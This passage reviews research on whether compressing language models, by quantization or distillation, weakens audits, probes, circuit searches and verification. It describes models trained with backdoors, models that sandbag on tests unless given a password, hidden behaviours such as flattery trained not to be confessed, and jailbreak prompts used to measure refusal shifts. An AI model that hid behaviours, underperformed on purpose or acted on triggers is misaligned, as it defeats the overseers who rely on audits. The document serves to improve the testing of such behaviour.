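Attention heads store a key and a value for every earlier token. A head uses the keys to select which tokens to attend to, and the values are the information it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, which shrinks the cache that holds them. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so its cache is a seventh of the size it would otherwise be. Developers choose this design before training rather than compressing a finished model, but it saves memory in the same way.

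Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this design also makes circuits easier to find. Venkatesh compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, whose heads don't share keys and values, and removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many heads had to be removed.

| Model | Choosing the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
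|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that sharing concentrates a task in one or two attention heads. Since most leading models now use some form of sharing, they might be easier to analyse than people assume.

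The numbers don't support this conclusion well. Two of the Qwen models needed six removals on repeated sequences, and the paper gives two different counts for the smallest Qwen model on facts, one and eight. More seriously, a removal means something different in each family. In Qwen2.5, removing one set of keys and values disables all six or seven heads that share it, so on the names task the Qwen models failed after losing six or seven heads and the Pythia models after losing two to five. The difference on facts is much larger, but it depends on which facts are tested. The table uses facts that every model in a family knew. When Venkatesh used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, four removals were enough to make it fail.

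The heads that mattered may not be specific to one task. In the two larger Qwen models, the same group of heads in the first layer was crucial for both names and facts. Every later layer builds on the first, so disabling a quarter or half of its heads could damage almost anything the model does. This would also explain why Venkatesh found the same heads involved in easy and hard facts. The control experiment removed a head from a middle layer, so it couldn't rule out this explanation.

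Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a more suitable test on five other models and six tasks. They measured how much performance on each task fell when they removed that task's circuit of heads and MLP layers, and how much it fell when they removed the other tasks' circuits instead. Removing the task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points more with another. A component can therefore be essential to a task and still reveal little about how the model does it.

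Even if the counts were sound, six models from two families provide little more than one comparison. Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, and Venkatesh used different prompt styles for the two families when testing facts. Any of these could have caused the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect would require training matched models with and without sharing.

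Other studies don't settle the question. In Mistral-7B, groups of four heads share keys and values, and *A Implies B* (2024) reports that this made the model's circuit harder to trace. Changing one head could have little effect because others in its group outweighed it, so the researchers also had to test whole groups. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examines another memory-saving design, which DeepSeek uses. In the 114-million-weight model they studied, all five heads that continue repeated sequences were in a single layer out of 24, but they had no matched standard model for comparison.

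### More tests for the same money

Compression can make auditing faster even if it doesn't make the model's internals any clearer. With the speed-up that Frantar and colleagues got from 3-bit GPTQ, an auditor could run about 3.25 times as many prompts in the same time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. Running 3,250 prompts instead of 1,000 would raise the auditor's chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer from 63% to 96%.

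Compression can also let outsiders examine a model that would otherwise be too large for them. For example, some researchers were able to examine Kimi K2 only as a 4-bit copy because they didn't have room for a larger one.

If people use the compressed version, all of this is a gain. If they use the original, the auditor is measuring the wrong model, and extra prompts can't correct for that. The expected squared error in an estimated failure rate is

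$$d^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

where p is the failure rate of the version tested, n is the number of prompts, and d is the difference between that version's failure rate and the failure rate of the version in use. With a failure rate of 10%, 1,000 prompts to the right version give a typical error of 0.95 percentage points. Putting 3,250 prompts to a compressed copy gives a better estimate only if compression has changed the rate by less than about 0.8 points. Among the 4-bit versions that Kadadekar tested, refusal rates moved by up to 2.7 points in the mildest format and by more than 50 in the worst cases.

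An auditor can still use a compressed copy, which is easier to run, to search for prompts that cause failures, then try those prompts on the version in use. This avoids false positives, but it misses any failure that only the version in use has.

Compression can also make audits of a model's internals faster. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed each attention head in turn from GPT-2 and from its distilled student, DistilGPT2, running both on a CPU. The audit took 199 seconds for GPT-2 and 58 seconds for DistilGPT2, which has half as many heads to test and half as many layers to run for each test.

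In both DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, the five most important heads for a word-copying task mattered far more than randomly chosen heads. Huang then checked whether removing them hurt copying more than it hurt arithmetic. It clearly did in DistilGPT2. In GPT-2, random sets of heads showed as large a difference about 8% of the time, and 27% of the time in a bigger test. An auditor who ran only the first, quicker check might have told GPT-2's users that these heads specialise in copying, which the GPT-2 evidence doesn't support.

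### Faster circuit searches

Low precision can also speed up an audit of the original model. Automated circuit searches test one connection at a time by replacing the signal it carries and measuring the change in the output. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the attention head under test at 32 bits, the other heads at 8 bits and the rest of the model at 16 bits. On GPT-2, this cut the time for one search from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.23 GB to 4.24 GB.

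The table shows how well each search picked out the connections in known circuits, measured by AUC.

| Task | Full precision | Mixed precision | Everything at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Choosing a larger number | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Completing code documentation | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Rounding everything to 8 bits made the search nearly useless because the effects it looks for are small. In the FP8 format the study used, 8.3 rounds to 8, so if replacing a signal changes a sum from 8 to 8.3, the connection appears to have no effect.

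With mixed precision, the auditor gets a result about the original model and can see how much accuracy the shortcut loses. But the main tests covered only GPT-2 and two even smaller models. The number of connections also grows with the square of the number of components, so a search that runs 4.8 times as fast can handle only about 2.2 times as many components in the same time, even if each run takes no longer.

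### Proofs about quantized networks

Tests can't cover every possible input. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no input of a given kind can lead to a forbidden output. These proofs usually treat a network's numbers as exact, and rounding can invalidate them.

Suppose a network approves a loan when 0.26a − 0.34b is above zero, and an auditor proves that it never approves one when a is positive and b is at least 0.8 times a. For an applicant with a = 1 and b = 0.8, the score is −0.012, so the network refuses the loan. Rounding both weights to one decimal place changes the formula to 0.3a − 0.3b. The same applicant now scores 0.06 and is approved, so the proof, though correct for the original network, doesn't apply to the rounded one.

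The auditor could instead verify the quantized network directly. Its inputs can take only a limited number of values, but a network with 100 inputs of 4 bits each still has about 10^120 possible input combinations, too many to check one by one. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification is NP-complete for quantized networks, as it is for networks with exact numbers. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case.

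Verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete, whether or not the auditor states the safety rule in terms of individual bits. In principle, then, tools for quantized networks need not be much slower than existing ones. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had suggested that quantization makes verification harder, because it proved the problem PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Alsmann and colleagues showed that this proof applies only when the auditor states the rule in terms of individual bits and the number of bits is itself part of the problem. All these results concern simple feedforward networks, which make up only part of a language model.

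## How to test whether compression harms auditing

A good experiment has to be able to show either that compression harms auditing or that it doesn't. It also has to test both tools built for the original model and tools built for the compressed one, because the original tools can fail on the compressed model even when new ones work.

### Three measurements

The researcher scores one kind of tool three times, on the same test cases:

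1. A is the tool's score on the original model.
2. B is the score of the same tool, frozen, on the compressed model.
3. C is the score of a tool refitted to the compressed model.

These give the two losses:

$$\text{carry-over loss} = A - B, \qquad \text{readability loss} = A - C$$

Refitting recovers the difference, C − B. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful requests on the original model and 70% on the compressed one, and a probe refitted to the compressed model catches 87%. The carry-over loss is 20 percentage points. Refitting recovers 17 of them, and the other 3 are the readability loss.

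The refitted tool needs as many labelled examples and as much training as the first one had. Otherwise, poor training can make a readable model look unreadable, which may have happened with some of the new SAEs that Gupte and colleagues trained. If C is lower than B, the information is clearly still there, so the researcher should calculate the readability loss from B instead.

The score should measure whether verdicts are right or wrong, for example with recall (the share of harmful requests caught) at a fixed false-alarm rate. Scores based on the model's confidence can fall when only the confidence has changed. It also helps to report how much of the loss a new cut-off fixes, because moving a probe's cut-off is a much smaller repair than refitting the probe.

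Behavioural tests have nothing to refit, so the researcher compares the findings directly, such as the refusal rates of the original and compressed models. The judge that labels the answers can make more mistakes on one model than on the other, so people should relabel a sample of answers from both.

### Controls

Some results change even without compression. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When they changed the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor, the figure was 2.4% to 2.8%. This noise floor is much lower for probes that read prompts, so the researcher should measure it separately for each tool. For tools that start from random values, such as SAEs, the researcher should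 also fit several to the original model and measure how much they differ.

A second control adds random numbers to the weights, scaled to the same size as the quantization error. If the audit tool does as badly on this model as on the quantized one, the harm comes from the size of the disturbance rather than anything specific to quantization.

The third control is an uncompressed model that is no more accurate than the compressed one. Weak models may be hard to audit even when they haven't been compressed. Fu and colleagues' lie detectors did badly on a pruned Llama model, but that model had also lost 22 points on yes-or-no questions. An earlier checkpoint from the original model's training would make a good comparison, if one exists with about the same accuracy as the compressed model. A separately trained smaller model is a worse match because it differs in many other ways.

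Researchers should also test several strengths of compression. If compression is what harms auditing, the harm should mostly grow as the number of bits falls. Researchers can also see whether auditing tools fail at milder compression than the model does.

Finally, the tests should use the same kernels and serving software as the deployed model. When Kübler and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B in the serving program vLLM, its accuracy was 18%, against 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller in a spot check with other software, which suggests a bug in vLLM, but people using vLLM would still have got the bad answers. Running the same rounded weights in ordinary arithmetic as well would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the software.

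That extra run might explain a result from image classifiers. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, trained two classifiers, each with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give one fixed answer whenever a small white square appears in the picture. They then ran five backdoor detectors on each classifier. At full precision, Neural Cleanse caught both backdoors and the other four detectors caught neither. At 8 bits, none of the five caught either backdoor, although the square still triggered the fixed answer more than 99% of the time.

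For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model give that answer, and it flags any answer that needs an unusually small change. At 8 bits, it returned the same size, 27.9, for every answer, which suggests that the search made no progress. Pandey and Ye attribute this to the effect of rounding on the gradients that guide the search. But Neural Cleanse still caught the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier at 4 bits, where the rounding was coarser. The 4-bit test simulated rounding in ordinary arithmetic, while the 8-bit test used special integer routines, which may not have passed usable gradients back to the search. If so, an auditor could fix the problem by running the same 8-bit weights in ordinary arithmetic.

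### Real rounding errors and matched ones

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, November 2026) makes the most thorough use of the random-change control so far. It tests whether refusal changes because of the particular errors that rounding makes or only because of their size. The study covers findings about behaviour, so it bears on carry-over and not on readability.

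Kaya quantized three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights to 4 bits by plain rounding and tested them in two ways. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and had to continue that reply. In the "free start", it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safeguards, and wrote the whole reply itself. Kaya set the main tests in advance and used 8-bit versions, which quantization barely damages, as a baseline. The verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the forced-start prompts with those versions, but the overall rates hardly changed.

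At 4 bits, results changed significantly for two of the six combinations of model and test, in opposite directions. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not simply become safer.

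For these two cases, Kaya then built models with artificial errors. If W is a matrix of original weights and E is its rounding error, the 4-bit model has weights W + E and the mirror-image model has weights W − E. Other models had the same errors shuffled within each block of 64 weights, random noise of the same size, half the real error, or twice the real error. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points.

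| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit version | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Shuffled and random versions of the rounding error produced average changes of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 points for Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated change, and larger errors had larger effects. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

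That conclusion is sound but narrower than the title's question. If a model's behaviour responds roughly in proportion to small changes in its weights, reversing any change will reverse its effect, and random changes will average out near zero. One of the random-noise versions would probably behave the same way if someone reversed or doubled its noise. We can conclude that quantization is worse than noise only if the real version stands out from the random ones. Llama's real version is 9 points from the average of its six artificial versions, which is less than two standard deviations, since their standard deviation is about 5 points. Qwen's real version is nearly three standard deviations away. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only where the real version had already shown a shift, which makes the real version more likely to look extreme.

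Neither the size of the error nor the number of bits determines how compression affects refusals. On the same forced-start test, AWQ at 4 bits raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.8 points, while a popular 4-bit GGUF format lowered them by 1.2 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

An internal measurement did not predict the shifts well either. In 4-bit Qwen, activations moved away from the refusal direction, as one would expect if the model had become more compliant. But in one of the random-noise versions, they moved almost as far without an increase in harmful replies. Across 15 versions of the model, the correlation between the change in activations and the change in harmful replies was −0.44, which was not statistically significant.

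The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain because the AI judge missed many harmful replies. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which version had produced them. By those labels, Qwen's share of harmful replies rose by 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The whole experiment took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, so computing needs are no reason to leave such controls out.

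### Whether a cheaper measurement could replace the audit

Developers often check a compressed model by measuring its KL divergence from the original, which takes far less computation than running a set of benchmarks. Auditors could skip most retests if divergence also predicted carry-over loss, but the half-error version of Llama suggests it may not. Its predictions on harmless text had barely changed, yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

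*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well divergence predicts ordinary benchmark scores, using 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all versions, higher divergence tended to go with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the ones people would choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24.

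Their explanation is that flips can make answers better or worse. In the versions closest to the original, divergence correlated with the number of changed answers (0.94 and 0.55) but had no significant overall correlation with the share of those changes that were improvements. Kübler and colleagues report two quantized versions of Llama-3.1 8B that each changed about 9% of results, but one lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other lost none.

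The finding of no correlation near the original should be treated with some caution, partly because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of that group at a point where the correlation inside it was not significant. They got similar results for versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but when scores are nearly equal there is little to predict. With only 17 versions, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Divergence is a good way to reject badly damaged versions, and researchers could test whether it also predicts losses in probes or SAEs by recording it alongside A, B and C.

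### Models with a known hidden trait

Researchers train models to have a hidden trait and score auditors on whether they find it. They can't score auditors this way on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what there is to find. Researchers studying compression also have to check how strong the trait is in each compressed version.

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) shows how much this matters. Masud and Shefa gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas through subliminal learning, by training it on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that preferred pandas. They trained control models on a neutral teacher's numbers. A third group learned the preference openly, from text about pandas, until it was about as strong as in the first group. They then quantized all the models with two methods, HQQ and NF4. The table shows the average probability that a model named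 the panda as its favourite animal, with a range where the two training runs differed.

| Version | Controls | Learned from numbers | Learned openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17% | 53–56% | 51% |
| HQQ, 8-bit | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 17% | 61–67% | 50–52% |
| NF4, 4-bit | 18% | 28–30% | 51–53% |

At 4 bits, one method strengthened the subliminal preference and the other removed most of it, though their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. Shuffling HQQ's rounding errors within blocks of 64 weights left the preference anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 times its 16-bit strength, measured as the gap from the controls. The openly taught preference varied much less. Masud and Shefa can't tell whether that is because of how the models learned it or because open teaching, which took 9 training steps compared with 342 for training on the numbers, changed the weights less.

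Auditors might find the preference less often in the NF4 version because the preference is weaker there, not because compression made the model harder to examine. A fair comparison would use an uncompressed model with an equally weak preference, such as one trained for less time.

Internal evidence can also mislead an auditor. The activation direction that training had added kept over 93% of its strength under both 4-bit HQQ and random noise of the same size, yet HQQ raised the share of panda answers and one sample of noise lowered it by more than 20 points. Masud and Shefa don't report the direction's strength under NF4, which would have been the most informative case. The study covers one model and one harmless preference, and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

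### Auditing games

In an auditing game, auditors look for a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of models made for this purpose. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and all trained not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and makes ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any guess is right.

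The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has the model complete a wide variety of texts. SAEs helped little overall. In one case, an SAE picked out features for programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator still didn't work out what the model was doing. Damage to an SAE may not affect an audit if the intact SAE wasn't helping, so a study of compression should measure both how accurate the auditors' tools are and whether the auditors reach the right answer.

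Auditing games also need harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. One team trained five models. Two were trained to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two underperforming models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each of them was underperforming on purpose, and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. It classified only one of the five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

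Including harmless models would matter even more in an auditing game with compressed models, because compression can lower test scores and produce odd answers, which look like signs of deliberate underperformance. An auditor who flagged every compressed model would catch all those that underperform deliberately but would fail to distinguish them from harmless ones.

No published auditing game seems to have scored auditors on both the original and compressed versions of the same language models. The AuditBench models would be a good place to start, since they are public. Researchers could quantize each one in two ways, measure how strong its hidden behaviour still is, and add compressed models that have no hidden behaviour. An AI investigator can audit both versions of a model without remembering the first audit, which human auditors can't do.

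The results would be less precise than they look. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 16 times on each model, or 896 times in all, but repeated runs on the same model are not independent. The effective sample size is closer to the number of models, 56, or even the number of behaviours, 14. We would also learn little from the hardest type of model, because the investigator's average success rate on it was only 22% and could not fall much.

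### How many test cases

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests on the original model, and a researcher wants to know whether recall falls to 85% on the compressed one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each model gets its own set of harmful requests, the number needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times0.10+0.85\times0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

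The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Giving both models the same requests takes far fewer, because most verdicts don't change and the unchanged ones add no noise. Kübler and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, known as McNemar's test. Let p be the share of verdicts that change in either direction and d the net loss. If the compressed version misses 7% of the requests that the monitor used to catch and catches 2% that it used to miss, then p is 0.09 and d is 0.05:

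$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p}+0.84\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2} \approx 280$$

The saving depends on how many verdicts change. If the monitor stopped catching 10% of the requests and started catching another 5%, recall would fall by the same 5 points, but the researcher would need about 470 requests. Before the main test, a small pilot can estimate the share of verdicts that change.

These figures count only harmful requests, and the researcher also needs enough harmless ones to set the false-alarm rate. A sample of 280 supports a conclusion about only one compressed version of one model. To make a claim about 4-bit quantization in general, the researcher would need to test many compressed versions, no matter how many requests each one gets.

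Auditors can leave out some test cases whose results stay the same across repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on a 12,032-question exam with slightly random sampling, and the result never changed on 5,604 of the questions. The remaining questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 results that quantizing the attention cache flipped. The shorter test detects a change more efficiently, but it exaggerates how common changes are, so an auditor who needs the actual recall still has to use a representative set.

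### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small study can easily miss a serious loss. Suppose a researcher tests a monitor on 100 harmful requests, and the compressed version misses four that the original caught but catches one that the original missed. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 90% interval for the loss in recall runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the result is compatible with either no change or a 6-point drop.

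To show that a loss is too small to matter, the researcher needs an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, called two one-sided tests. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say 3 points, then runs one test of whether the data rule out a loss of more than 3 points and another of whether they rule out a gain of more than 3. If the data rule out both, the two versions are equivalent for practical purposes. A simpler way to apply the same rule is to check that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3.

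The study with 100 requests fails this test. The study with 800 requests, where 28 detections were lost and 20 gained, passes because the interval for the drop in detection rate runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. Neither study found a significant difference, but only the larger one is evidence that the monitor still works after compression.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. When Kübler and colleagues quantized the attention cache of Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, which was statistically significant. The 90% interval for the drop is roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the two versions are equivalent for anyone who can accept a loss of 1 point.

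Showing equivalence takes more requests when the margin is narrow. If 9% of verdicts change and the gains and losses truly balance, an 80% chance of passing takes about 310 requests with a margin of 5 percentage points and about 1,900 with a margin of 2. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect worth caring about. For a monitor, that depends on how much harm a missed request does. If a monitor faces 10,000 dangerous requests a year, each percentage point of recall it loses lets 100 more through.

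Kaya used an equivalence margin of 5 points. According to the AI judge, two of the three models were equivalent to their originals with a forced start. Kaya could not confirm this with the hand labels. They covered only some of the replies, so the 90% interval for Llama was wide, from −9.1 to 10.7 points.

### Results that would count for and against the claim

Suppose the researchers decide in advance that a 2-point difference in recall doesn't matter, and collect enough cases to measure differences that small. The table shows four possible results, as percentages of harmful requests caught. The fourth column is for a tool fitted to an uncompressed model as accurate as the compressed one.

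| Original | Frozen tool | Refitted tool | Equally accurate uncompressed model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 90 | 90 | Compression did no harm that matters |
| 90 | 70 | 89 | 90 | The old tool fails, but the model is as readable as before |
| 90 | 70 | 75 | 76 | The model is harder to examine, probably because it is weaker |
| 90 | 70 | 75 | 89 | Compression itself made the model harder to examine |

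Only the last row supports the claim that compression harms readability. The evidence would be stronger if the loss grew with the strength of compression, and if auditors also found fewer hidden traits in the compressed model when those traits were as strong as in the original. The compressed model would also have to be one that a developer might release. If random weight changes of the same size did as much damage, the compressed model would still be harder to examine, but the harm would not be specific to rounding.

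One such case would prove that compression can make a model harder to examine. To show that it usually does, researchers would have to choose a range of models and compression methods before seeing any results, and find the same pattern in most of them. If refitted tools matched the originals across that range, the result would cast serious doubt on that claim. The tests would have to include weak signals as well as strong ones, because a probe for blatantly harmful requests could pass on almost any model that still works.
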